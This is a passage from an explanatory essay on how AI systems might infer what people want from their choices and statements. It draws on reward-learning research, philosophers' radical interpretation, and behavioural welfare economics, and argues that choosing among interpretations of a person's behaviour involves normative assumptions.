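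He also suspects that much of the difficulty is hidden in the first step. To collect a partial preference, a machine has to find out which of two things a person prefers and what model of the world she had in mind. It would need something like our ability to see people as having beliefs and desires. Training the machine to predict behaviour might not provide this, because the best predictions may use concepts much more detailed than ours. For example, a person who says she wants to be healthy isn't talking about particular organs. With better technology she might be happy to become a cyborg, but a machine that had learned her preference as a description of her organs would try to prevent it.

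Steiner trusts the fourth step least. People often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous for a machine to act on.

A commenter replied that all of machine learning must handle new situations, so we may not need special methods for values. The commenter suggested that the machine could find every reasonable way of extending a person's preferences, invent cases where these conflict, and ask her about those cases. Steiner answered that people are unreliable about situations far from their experience, and sometimes say foolish things to protect their self-image. Asking more questions reduces the machine's uncertainty about what she would say, but it most needs to ask about unfamiliar cases, where her answers are the worst guide to what she wants.

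### Treating every signal as a choice

Speech is only one way people reveal what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret instructions, corrections, praise and even switching a robot off as noisily rational choices. The observer has to specify the options the person chose from and a grounding function, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of each option based on the reward of that behaviour, or the average reward if the option allows several behaviours.

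Someone who switches off a robot makes it stay where it is, when she could have done nothing and let it carry on. If staying is worth 0 and β is 1, she switches it off with probability 0.95 when carrying on is worth -3, and with probability 0.05 when it is worth +3. The robot can therefore infer, at odds of about 20 to 1, that it was about to do something bad.

When a person gives an instruction in words, this approach lets the robot learn from what she didn't say. "Do not go into the water" allows a robot to stand still, so a robot that took the words literally might never move. Suppose it can stay where it is or cross by the grass, and the person could have said "stay" instead. If she wants it to stay, staying is worth 2 and crossing 0. Saying "stay" is then worth 2, while the instruction about water allows both behaviours and is worth their average, 1, so she gives that instruction with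 probability 0.27. If she wants it to cross, the two values swap, saying "stay" is worth 0, and the probability is 0.73. A robot told to keep out of the water should therefore think it 2.7 times as likely that she wants it to cross as that she wants it to stay.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to several other signals. Studies have found that people reward and punish a robot relative to how well they expected it to do, so a punishment means the robot did worse than expected, not necessarily that it did badly. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet. Even the choice of signal is informative, since someone who switches a robot off has decided that correcting it wouldn't be enough.

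The gift example fits this scheme too. When the woman gets the phone, she can say "happy", which we ground as keeping the phone, or "unhappy", which we ground as having the sword instead. If the sword is better by 2 and β is 1, she says "unhappy" 88% of the time. With enough remarks, we could now estimate how strong her preference is, as well as which gift she prefers.

But this grounding is the regret assumption in another form, and making β positive excludes the anti-rational reading. If her grandmother is in the room, a better grounding might be "grandmother is pleased" and "grandmother is hurt", and then we learn nothing about swords from her words. The formula doesn't determine which grounding is right. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people might infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

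The robot combines several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the signals are independent once we know the reward. Politeness breaks this assumption as well. A guest who thanks her host ten times may be following one rule of good manners, but the robot would count her thanks as ten separate pieces of evidence that she enjoyed herself.

### Gaps between words and choices

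Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which we infer from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and says that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially acceptable answers, while revealed preferences also reflect context and trade-offs. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that the two differ systematically in people and may do so in AI systems. Its experiments therefore make models carry out the tasks they choose.

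Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people's choices or their written instructions help an AI more when it acts for them. The 267 American subjects chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Both tasks could affect their pay. The subjects then chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the AI.

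Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of a subject's new choices from their earlier choices, and 71% from instructions the subject had written. Two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions. The instructions seem to have done worse because of how people write them, since instructions written by an AI did about as well as the full set of choices. Earlier choices worked better for about half the subjects and instructions for a quarter, with no difference for the rest. Subjects asked to pick which of the two the AI should use did no better than chance at picking the one that worked better for them.

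The gap was larger for subjects whose choices often violated the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed $8 to an 80% chance of $12, but prefer a 20% chance of $12 to a 25% chance of $8. Both probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so under the theory her preference shouldn't change. People like this were harder to predict from either source, but especially from their instructions.

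An average difference of three percentage points is less than half a choice out of 13. More importantly, the test uses later choices as the correct answers. If a subject writes "always take the higher average payment", then loses her nerve and takes the safe lottery, the test counts this against her instructions, even though she might regret the choice and wish the AI had followed them. Ellis and Huang show that earlier choices predict later ones slightly better than written instructions do, but not which of the two is closer to what people want.

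Even sincere statements can fail to determine a person's reward function. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people who agree on a value such as truthfulness define it in conflicting ways. Two people who both ask for truthful answers might therefore need different reward functions. Choices can be ambiguous too. A choice between two robot paths doesn't show whether the person cared about speed or safety, but asking for their reasons may help. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model on people's reasons as well as their choices.

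Researchers also have to decide what people mean when they say that one short clip of behaviour is better than another. They usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But if a robot earns a reward only on reaching a door, a clip of it walking towards the door and a clip of it walking away both earn 0, and most people would still prefer the first. Regret explains this preference, because walking away gives up more of the reward the robot could have earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that differences in this kind of regret predict people's answers better than differences in total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead describes training people or changing the question so that their answers fit the model the algorithm assumes.

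The timing of a statement also matters. When people rate an AI's advice immediately, they don't yet know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) instead collects ratings after showing people a simulation of what would happen if they followed the advice. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these later ratings gave users better results than training on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high. This supports Armstrong's preference for felt regret over other statements, since people express regret after they have seen what they got. But people are rating a simulated future, and the paper notes that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of a decision that plays out over many stages.

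## How philosophers and economists choose among interpretations

Philosophers asked how to work out what a stranger believes and wants long before anyone gave the task to a machine. Economists had a similar problem, because they use people's choices to judge whether a tax or a subsidy leaves those people better off. Both groups found that many explanations fit the same behaviour, and both proposed explicit rules, which are also normative assumptions, for choosing among them.

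### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis each described a radical interpreter, who has to work out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing a word of her language. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call this person Karla, and their interpreter knows every physical fact about her, including what she would do in any situation and what happens in her brain. These facts go beyond the complete policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but the interpreter still needs principles to infer her beliefs, desires and meanings from them.

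Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter translates Karla's language so that as many as possible of the sentences she holds true are true. Suppose she agrees with a certain sentence whenever it rains. The sentence could mean "it is raining", or it could mean "it is dry", in which case she is wrong every time. Charity rules out the second translation. An observer might similarly rule out the anti-rational account of the woman who books an exercise class and then watches television.

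Lewis also had a principle of charity, under which the interpreter attributes to Karla the beliefs that would be reasonable given her evidence. He combined it with a Rationalization Principle, under which the interpreter must find beliefs and desires that make her choices maximise expected utility. (An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) This principle also excludes the anti-rational account. Lewis justified it by arguing that decision theory only organises truisms about people that everyone already knows, and that these truisms define the words "belief" and "desire". On this view, the anti-rational account is ruled out by definition, because someone who reliably and knowingly avoids a thing doesn't count as wanting it.

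Applied strictly, though, the principle also excludes the present-biased account, because in that account the woman fails to maximise what she wants. Lewis accepted that some people's desires have no single correct interpretation, and mentioned "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". The woman might be a milder case. Lewis thought any ambiguity beyond this kind of real confusion would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

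Davidson tolerated more ambiguity and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales. But switching scales doesn't change whether we need a coat, whereas switching interpretations of the woman's evening changes what an assistant should do. It should take her to the class under the present-biased account but leave her alone under the rational one.

Which interpretation counts as charitable also depends on the interpreter. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three interpreters with different beliefs, evidence and desires would each give Karla a different charitable interpretation. A keen runner might think it obvious that the woman's lapse was staying at home, while someone who hates gyms might think it was booking the class.

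### What a representation theorem proves

Decision theory seemed to offer a less personal method. A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can find a probability function and a utility function under which she always prefers the option with higher expected utility. An interpreter could then observe Karla's choices and calculate what she believes and wants.

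In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda objected that the same preferences also fit other beliefs combined with other decision rules. Suppose Karla can have a bet that is worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, or something worth 4 whatever the weather, and she takes the bet. We could say that she gives rain a probability of 0.5 and maximises expected utility, since the bet is then worth 5. But we could also replace every probability p with a degree of belief b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for what she is certain is false to 10 for what she is certain is true. We then give her a different rule for valuing an option:

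value = Σ (b × utility) - Σ utility, summed over the possible states of the world.

Her degree of belief is now 5.5 for rain and 5.5 for dry weather. The bet is worth 55 + 0 - 10 = 45, and the alternative is worth 22 + 22 - 8 = 36. Every option's value is nine times its expected utility, so the two descriptions of Karla always predict the same choices. *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives several more transformations of this kind, including one that replaces p with 10 to the power p.

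Beliefs and decision rules are both part of the planner, so Zynda's alternative doesn't change Karla's reward. But we can also reverse the sign of all her utilities and say that she minimises expected utility, and her choices again stay the same. A representation theorem therefore doesn't exclude the anti-rational account. To exclude it, an interpreter has to add something like Lewis's claim that having certain beliefs and desires just means being representable as an expected-utility maximiser who has them.

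Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that even that claim doesn't solve the interpreter's problem, because every existing theorem either allows several interpretations, applies only to people unlike any real person, or requires information that the interpreter can't get.

Lewis and Davidson both relied on a theorem for the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, which makes fairly modest demands on people but leaves several interpretations standing. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. If p and u are one pair of functions that fits Karla's preferences, then so are

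q(X) = p(X) × (1 + c × u(X)) and v(X) = u(X) / (1 + c × u(X)),

for any number c small enough to keep 1 + c × u(X) positive throughout. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example has Karla compare two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. With made-up numbers and c = 0.5, the two interpretations look like this.

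| | London: probability | London: utility | Copenhagen: probability | Copenhagen: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using p and u | 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Using q and v | 0.40 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |

The products are 0.40 for London and 0.25 for Copenhagen in both rows. Yet Karla thinks snow in Copenhagen and a career more likely in the top row, and snow in London and a career more likely in the bottom row. Her desires differ too, since she values the London outcome twice as much as the Copenhagen one in the top row and only one and a half times as much in the bottom row. Davidson's interpreter has an extra problem, because he has to know which sentences Karla holds true before he can apply the principle of charity, and that depends on her probabilities. The ambiguity would disappear if Karla's utilities had no limit, so that for anything she could imagine there was always something better,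 but it would be odd if people needed unlimited desires to have any desires at all.

Leonard Savage's theorem gives a single probability function, but it requires Karla to have preferences about impossible acts. For every consequence, there must be an act that produces it whatever happens. A later version needs only two such acts, but if Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must still have a preference about an act with exactly the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives another 200,000 years.

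Other theorems remove the ambiguity by adding information. James Joyce's theorem uses facts about which of two propositions Karla finds more likely, but the interpreter was supposed to discover those facts. Richard Bradley's uses her preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but we can't construct a choice that shows which conditional she would rather have true.

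An assistant that shares Karla's language could ask her, so this last difficulty matters less outside philosophy, though the assistant would then need an assumption about whether she answers sincerely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the prospects for a successful theorem are bleak, because its axioms would have to be weak enough for every person to satisfy and strong enough to leave only one interpretation, but they don't claim to have ruled one out. Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, also concludes that choices leave beliefs and desires radically underdetermined, and says that Lewis had argued this convincingly.

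### Making people reasonable, not just consistent

J. R. G. Williams found a particularly strange interpretation that passes every test of consistency. In this "bubble" interpretation, Karla thinks events outside her immediate surroundings are extremely unlikely and doesn't care about them. If she booked a flight, wrote to her sister or voted, the interpretation would explain each action by its effects on those surroundings.

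Williams proposes choosing the interpretation that makes Karla most responsive to reasons. Formal rationality requires only that her beliefs, desires and actions fit together, while substantive rationality also requires her to believe what her evidence supports and to want things there is some reason to want. The bubble interpretation fails because Karla has plenty of evidence about the rest of the world and good reasons to care about her sister.

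This rule also excludes some pairs that the Rationalization Principle accepts. Under the greedy pair, everyone is perfectly rational because they are rewarded for doing whatever they do, but it's hard to think of a reason for wanting that. The rule counts against the indifferent pair too, because someone who wants nothing is ignoring every reason she has.

The rule is harder to apply to the woman's evening. On the rational account, she acts sensibly on a slightly vain desire, since she gets a reward from booking a class she doesn't mean to attend. On the present-biased account, she has a sensible desire for the benefits of exercise but fails to act on it. To apply Williams's rule, we have to decide whether vanity or weakness of will is more unreasonable. Hattiangadi has argued in separate work that the rule still leaves the interpretation underdetermined.

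The rule could also wrongly flatter the person. Some people have petty or self-destructive desires, but the interpretation of a spiteful remark that makes the speaker seem most reasonable may be that she was trying to help. An assistant that accepted this interpretation would help her pursue a kind goal she doesn't have.

### Predicting people and serving them

Daniel Dennett justifies the intentional stance on more practical grounds. We treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. We do this because it works. Physics best predicts where a planet will be next month, but the best way to predict what AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, will do is to assume that it is trying to win.

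The intentional stance excludes interpretations that predict badly or are too clumsy to use. But all compatible pairs make the same predictions, so we can choose between them only by how easy they are to use. If we just want to know whether the woman will be at the gym tonight, the rational, present-biased and anti-rational accounts of her evening are equally good.

Armstrong describes a more general preference stance, in which we treat an object as having preferences without assuming that it is good at satisfying them. He accepts that Dennett's stance can allow for a lot of irrationality, for example by giving the agent false beliefs. The main difference is that we use Dennett's stance to predict what someone will do, and Armstrong's to find out what she prefers so that we can satisfy her preferences.

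In everyday life we hardly notice the difference. Armstrong suggests that our goals, our ideas about our own rationality and our ability to predict other people evolved together, so the explanation of someone's behavior that comes most easily to us also tends to predict it well. He says that if a machine without this ability concluded that everyone is fully rational, it wouldn't be wrong.

A commenter had objected that a person competently pursuing a good outcome and a person perversely pursuing a bad one would differ physically, so simplicity might distinguish them even if it can't distinguish the abstract pairs. Armstrong answered that "this agent has these preferences" isn't a fact about the world, but an interpretation that we adopt for some purpose. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume instead that there is a fact about what Karla wants, which the interpreter either finds or fails to find.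 If Armstrong is right, anyone defending a charitable interpretation has to say what it is good for, because they can't claim that it is more likely to be true.

### Letting choices speak for themselves

Many economists have tried to avoid relying on facts about what is in people's heads. In the theory of revealed preference, a person prefers x to y if she chooses x when she could have had y. What an agent chooses and what he prefers therefore cannot differ, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality* points out. Philosophers usually mean something different by preference. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats preferring x to y as the attitude of finding x more desirable or choiceworthy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine-learning researchers adopted the economists' approach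 when they began to infer rewards from behaviour, usually adding Boltzmann noise.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) explains two ways economists can defend the theory. They can say that choices are evidence of a person's hidden objectives, but then they must assume a planner that connects the two. Or they can say that choices are a good guide to someone's welfare simply because they are her choices, whatever produced them. Then they don't need a planner, and utility functions are just a convenient way to summarise and predict what people choose.

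Bernheim and Rangel take the second view. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009), Bernheim argues that searching for hidden objectives raises serious conceptual difficulties. But respecting someone's choices is hard when they conflict, as the woman's do. She chooses exercise at noon, if signing up counts as choosing it, and television in the evening.

Their rule is to respect a person's choices when they are consistent and accept ambiguity when they conflict. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y in a relevant situation where x is available. A situation consists of the available options and an "ancillary condition", a circumstance such as the time of day or the order of a list that may affect her choice but that the economist doesn't count as part of what she gets.

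The woman chooses between exercise and television under two ancillary conditions, noon and evening. She chooses television in the evening, so P* doesn't rank exercise above television. She chooses exercise at noon, so P* doesn't rank television above exercise either. Neither option therefore counts as an improvement on the other.

The rule can still rank other options. When staying at home would lose her a deposit, she chooses the class both at noon and in the evening, so exercise ranks above (P*) television with a lost deposit. If she also never pays for an evening of television that she could have for free, then free television P* television with a lost deposit. This excludes the anti-rational account, in which losing the deposit would be good for her. This exclusion rests on respect for her choices and requires no claim about how her mind works.

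### Why the rule never goes round in circles

Someone who uses a ranking to make a series of improvements shouldn't end up back where she started. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* can't lead to this, however erratic her choices are. Suppose a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and she is offered all three options at once. The presence of a rules out choosing b, the presence of b rules out c, and the presence of c rules out a. But she has to choose something, so this circle is impossible. The same argument works for a circle of any length, provided she would choose something from every finite set of options.

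They also prove that P* ranks more options than any other rule that never overrules a choice. Such a rule never ranks another option as better for a person than the one she chose in a relevant situation. So any rule that ranks more options than P* must treat some choices as mistakes.

P* can leave many pairs of options unranked. Suppose someone gives everything after today 95% of its value, and makes a fresh decision every day with the same bias. P* ranks a later reward above an earlier one only if she would choose it however the decision is staged, including when she has to resist temptation again each day. Bernheim and Rangel show that this requires multiplying the later reward by 0.95 for every day of delay. A reward a year away would therefore have to be more than 100 million times as large as one today (1 / 0.95³⁶⁵). They accept that in such cases P* may be useful only for short-term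 decisions.

The rule also depends on how we separate options from ancillary conditions. We could describe the woman as choosing among whole plans, such as "book the class and watch television". Then she consistently picks the same plan, so her choices don't conflict and we return to the rational account. When we counted the sign-up as a choice of exercise, we had already ruled out the possibility that she likes booking for its own sake.

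Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if someone else made the decision for her. The colour of a car wouldn't change, so it is part of the option. The time at which she chooses would change, because it would become the time at which someone else chooses, so it is an ancillary condition. The pleasure of booking is harder to classify. If she likes having a place in the class, she would still have that pleasure if someone else booked it, but if she likes being the sort of person who books, she might not. They allow economists to draw the line in different places, but say their method at least shows where a disagreement comes from.

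### Deciding which choice was the mistake

We have to exclude one of her choices to rank exercise and television. If we ignore her evening choice, exercise ranks above television under P*, as the present-biased account implies. If we ignore her noon choice, television ranks above exercise. Bernheim and Rangel describe arguments for both. At noon she is calm and away from the temptation, but perhaps people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. They say we can't settle this from the pattern of choices.

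Asking her which of her choices should count wouldn't settle the question, because she would have to answer either before the evening or during it. If she answers beforehand, her answer is itself a choice made at a distance from the temptation, so it can't show impartially that such choices are the better guide. We would also have to decide whether her answer should outrank the choices it is about, and asking her that would raise the same question again.

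Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know the traffic comes from the right. Their stepping out is not evidence that they want to be hit. Evidence other than choices can help identify such mistakes, such as a test of what a person knew or a brain scan showing damage to the areas that process what she sees. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drug use disrupts the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so choices made around those cues are a poor guide to welfare.

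By this standard, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options when she made it and chooses differently when she understands them. The woman knows what the class and the television are like. Unless someone shows that the sofa affects her the way a drug cue affects an addict, neither of her choices counts as a mistake, and the rule still gives no ranking.

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices alone can't identify preferences, so economists need a model of people's mistakes as well as their wants. For example, suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, and a gambler can win $10 if it lands heads next or $9 if it lands tails. She bets on tails. If she makes no mistake about probability, she must value money more when the coin lands tails. More plausibly, she values money equally either way and wrongly thinks tails is due. She must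 then give tails a probability above 10/19, or about 53%.

The model excludes pairs in which the gambler cares about the coin itself, because hardly anyone does. Excluding them lets us measure her mistake and say that she would be better off betting on heads. Bernheim and Rangel agree that if we understood someone's thinking well enough, we could work out which options she believed she had and treat her as choosing among those. But they suspect that in most cases this is beyond present-day economics, neuroscience and psychology.

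In the woman's case, a model of mistakes can identify one error with some confidence. If she predicts at noon that she will go to the class and never goes, her prediction is wrong. That doesn't show what she ought to do in the evening, because she could correct the error either by going to the class or by no longer booking it.

### The rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the strategy of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They call this preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that it models each human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that prevents the agent from acting on them.

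In planner-reward terms, the inner agent is a reward function with a fully rational planner, and the shell is whatever turns that planner into the one we observe. Infante and colleagues object that economists don't explain how the inner agent thinks, but assume that it is rational and that removing the errors would leave one definite set of preferences.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students first received the mug and then said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

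In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar. Today's hunger is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but a worker who ignored it could reasonably choose either an apple or a Mars bar.

Even a formal theory of rationality leaves this kind of question open. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both. Expected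 utility theory implies that one of the choices must change, but it doesn't determine which.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When several companies sell the same electricity at different prices, we can safely assume that customers would rather pay less, so a customer who gets lost in complicated tariffs and pays more has made a mistake. We can rank these options by price, whatever the customer thinks of them, but we have no similar way to rank apples and Mars bars.

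They find the problem in the work of Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend "nudges", changes in how options are presented that steer people towards better choices. Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off by those people's own judgement, and they count a decision as bad if people wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. But in their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and Thaler and Sunstein say these customers lack well-formed preferences. So it is unclear whose judgement the cafeteria's director would be following when she moves the fruit to the front.

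This criticism applies to Kőszegi and Rabin's approach when there is nothing like a coin or a price to establish what people want. It applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which assumes no hidden preferences. In the mug example, their rule would leave a range of values undecided.

Hausman replied to the criticism, and in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he didn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Hausman defends purified preferences as a way to measure welfare, but has serious doubts about using nudges as policy. A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, tries to keep preference purification without the inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, we ask only what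 her preferences would be if they were coherent, so we don't have to imagine a flawless reasoner inside her.

This removes the odd psychology, but coherence alone may still not give an answer. Someone who would choose $4 over a mug but refuse to sell the same mug for $6 could become coherent by valuing it at $3 in both situations or at $7 in both. The woman who books the exercise class could become coherent by going to it or by cancelling her membership.

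## Whether the choice of assumption is a value judgement

Principles of charity and rules for welfare economics choose between interpretations that fit a person's behaviour equally well. So does every other assumption that picks one compatible pair over another. The argument for calling these assumptions normative goes as follows:

1. Many planner-reward pairs are compatible with a person's policy, and they all predict the same behaviour.
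2. Observing her behaviour therefore can't change the odds between them.
3. An assistant that serves the inferred reward does different things under different pairs.
4. So the assumption that picks the pair also decides what the assistant does for her.

The first two steps follow from the definition of a compatible pair. The third holds for the woman who books an exercise class and watches television, since each account of her evening leads to a different recommendation, but it doesn't hold everywhere. On both the present-biased and rational accounts, she would rather not lose a deposit for nothing, so an assistant could protect it without choosing between the two accounts.

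The argument doesn't yet show that the choice is a value judgement. Suppose rescuers can't find out in time whether anyone is alive behind a collapsed tunnel wall. What they do depends on what they assume, and how much danger they should accept is a question of value. But the assumption that there is a survivor is still a guess about a fact. To show that assumptions about a planner are different, we have to argue either that the inferred reward is a claim about what an assistant ought to do, or that there is no fact to guess at.

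### The comparison with Hume

The philosopher David Hume argued that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of this problem. In their version, the person's behaviour corresponds to what is, her reward function to what ought to be, and the assumption about her planner to the extra premise.

The comparison is loose because "She wants to exercise" is a claim about a person, and it leads to an ought only if somebody should help her get what she wants. Dale and Saad question that step in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, where they say it is far from obvious that AI systems should serve human preferences, since some people are sociopaths or sadists. Even if an assistant had inferred a sadist's reward perfectly, it would still need a reason to serve it.

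Armstrong and Mindermann's result is also narrower than Hume's, because it covers only facts about behaviour, while Hume separated values from facts of every kind.

The comparison works better if we consider why anyone wants to know the reward. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong attributes preferences to people in order to work out what would satisfy them. If "her reward" means "whatever an assistant should pursue on her behalf", then a claim about her reward is a claim about what ought to happen, and Hume's gap applies directly.

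### Discovering a reward or defining it

Armstrong goes further in his post on regret, where he says normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward, not a way of converging on a reward she already had.

*Learning values, or defining them?* explains this by comparing two questions. One is whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. We can't check, but we think the question has a definite answer, because a probe sent to the right place would find the teapot if it were there. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Diego Maradona scored Argentina's first goal with his hand, which is illegal, but the referee allowed it and Argentina went through. We already know everything relevant about the match, so the answer depends on whether winning means getting the official result or getting it within the rules.

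Armstrong thinks that asking what someone really wants is usually more like the question about the match. A reader of a related post, *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, objected that anyone can look up the answer to that question. That is true of the official result, because football's rules let the referee decide it, but we have no agreed rule of this kind for what a person wants.

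The distinction affects how researchers respond when a method gives strange results. Many papers say that people have a true reward R and offer a procedure P for finding it. A researcher who thinks this way will try to bring P closer to R, even though nobody has defined R well enough to measure the distance. Armstrong would rather ask whether P is a good definition of the reward for the purpose at hand. Similarly, if we define the winner of a match by the official result, a team can win through a foul that the referee missed. We can ask whether we mind that without supposing that the other team really won.

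Armstrong's best evidence that some questions about what people want have no hidden answer is an American survey from 1950. When people heard the question about communist journalists first, 36% agreed that these journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, and 66% then said the same about American journalists in the Soviet Union. With the order reversed, 90% agreed about the Americans and 73% about the communists. If the two groups of respondents were otherwise alike, the order of the questions would have changed the answer about communist journalists for at least 37% of people. Armstrong calls such values underdetermined, and thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer was the real one.

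The survey shows that many people had no settled view about foreign journalists, but they may have had settled views on other subjects. Armstrong accepts that some respondents probably had firm convictions even on this one. His claim is therefore more convincing for some wants than for others. Few people, for example, would change their minds about wanting to keep their eyesight because two questions were asked in a different order.

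Another problem with treating the procedure as a definition is that a definition can't be wrong about the thing it defines. Suppose the procedure's output is that the woman wants to lose her savings. We would naturally say the output is wrong, but the definition rules that out. Armstrong can reply that it is a bad definition by our own judgement. But we seem to judge it bad because of what we believed she wanted before we had any procedure.

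### Three reasons to change a price

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong tests what makes us call something a bias by imagining people offering money for a product in three situations. In the first, they hear a random number beforehand, and offer more if it is high. In the second, the seller either compliments or insults them, and they offer more after a compliment. The third is like the second, except that the insults, compliments and offers are broadcast to the world.

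Suppose that in each situation a woman offers 8 for a mug in the favourable case and 6 in the unfavourable one. (Only the effect of the random number comes from experiments. Armstrong says he would bet that the compliment has an effect.) An assistant that bids for her has to decide whether to copy these changes. If they are a bias, it might bid 7 every time, but if they express something she wants, it should bid 8 or 6 as she would.

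Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. The change in price is the same in each case, so the different verdicts depend on whether we think its cause matters. A random number in a quiet classroom seems irrelevant to anyone's values, but people's values do seem to bear on whether to give a good price to someone who has just humiliated them in public.

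Apparently formal rules of rationality depend on the same judgement. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. We can apply it only once we know which situations count as the same. People who choose cereal over curry at breakfast and curry over cereal at lunch aren't irrational, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. Armstrong concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about "what doesn't matter, or about what shouldn't matter".

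Those two descriptions support different conclusions. If we are asking what doesn't matter to this woman, other evidence about her seems relevant. She might cross the street to avoid a rude seller, but she probably wouldn't cross it to avoid a number. If we assume that people tend to avoid what they dislike, that supports calling only the second effect a bias. But if we are asking what shouldn't matter to her, we have already made a value judgement.

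Armstrong adds that when people tell stories about themselves, they include a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, but leave out many small, isolated preferences, which they regard as quirks or compulsions. We call the random number's effect a mistake because it fits no such story, whereas the public insult fits a familiar one about shame. He admits that someone else could interpret the same behaviour through a different story.

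Economists often use a money pump to show that preferences are irrational. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap anything for something she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to get C, then B, then A again, and ends up with what she had before but $3 poorer. Nobody would want that, so her preferences must be mistaken.

A commenter on *Normative assumptions* pointed out that a money pump would be a good deal for someone who enjoyed the swaps. If each swap gives her pleasure worth 1.50, she gains 1.50 every time she goes round the cycle. Someone who keeps paying for any pleasure we don't know about can look like the victim of a money pump. The commenter concluded that a bias counts as a bias because it isn't the sort of thing we care about, and that we need psychology to find out what we do care about.

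### Preferences as psychological facts

If psychology can supply the missing step, the normative assumption might be an ordinary empirical hypothesis. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that preferences are an inadequate definition of human values. Drawing on reinforcement learning, research on emotion, and moral psychology, he proposes defining values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. On this view, we could test whether stated regret is accurate by measuring these representations and checking how often they match what the person says.

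*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) also treats values as having a structure we can investigate. People often value one thing because they value another and believe that the first leads to it. For example, a man may want a vaccination only because he wants to stay healthy. If he learned that the vaccine didn't work, he would stop wanting it. The paper argues that IRL finds preferences like the one for vaccination but misses the reward function that helped produce them. An assistant that treated the vaccination as a goal in itself would be wrong about how he thinks, and further evidence could correct the mistake.

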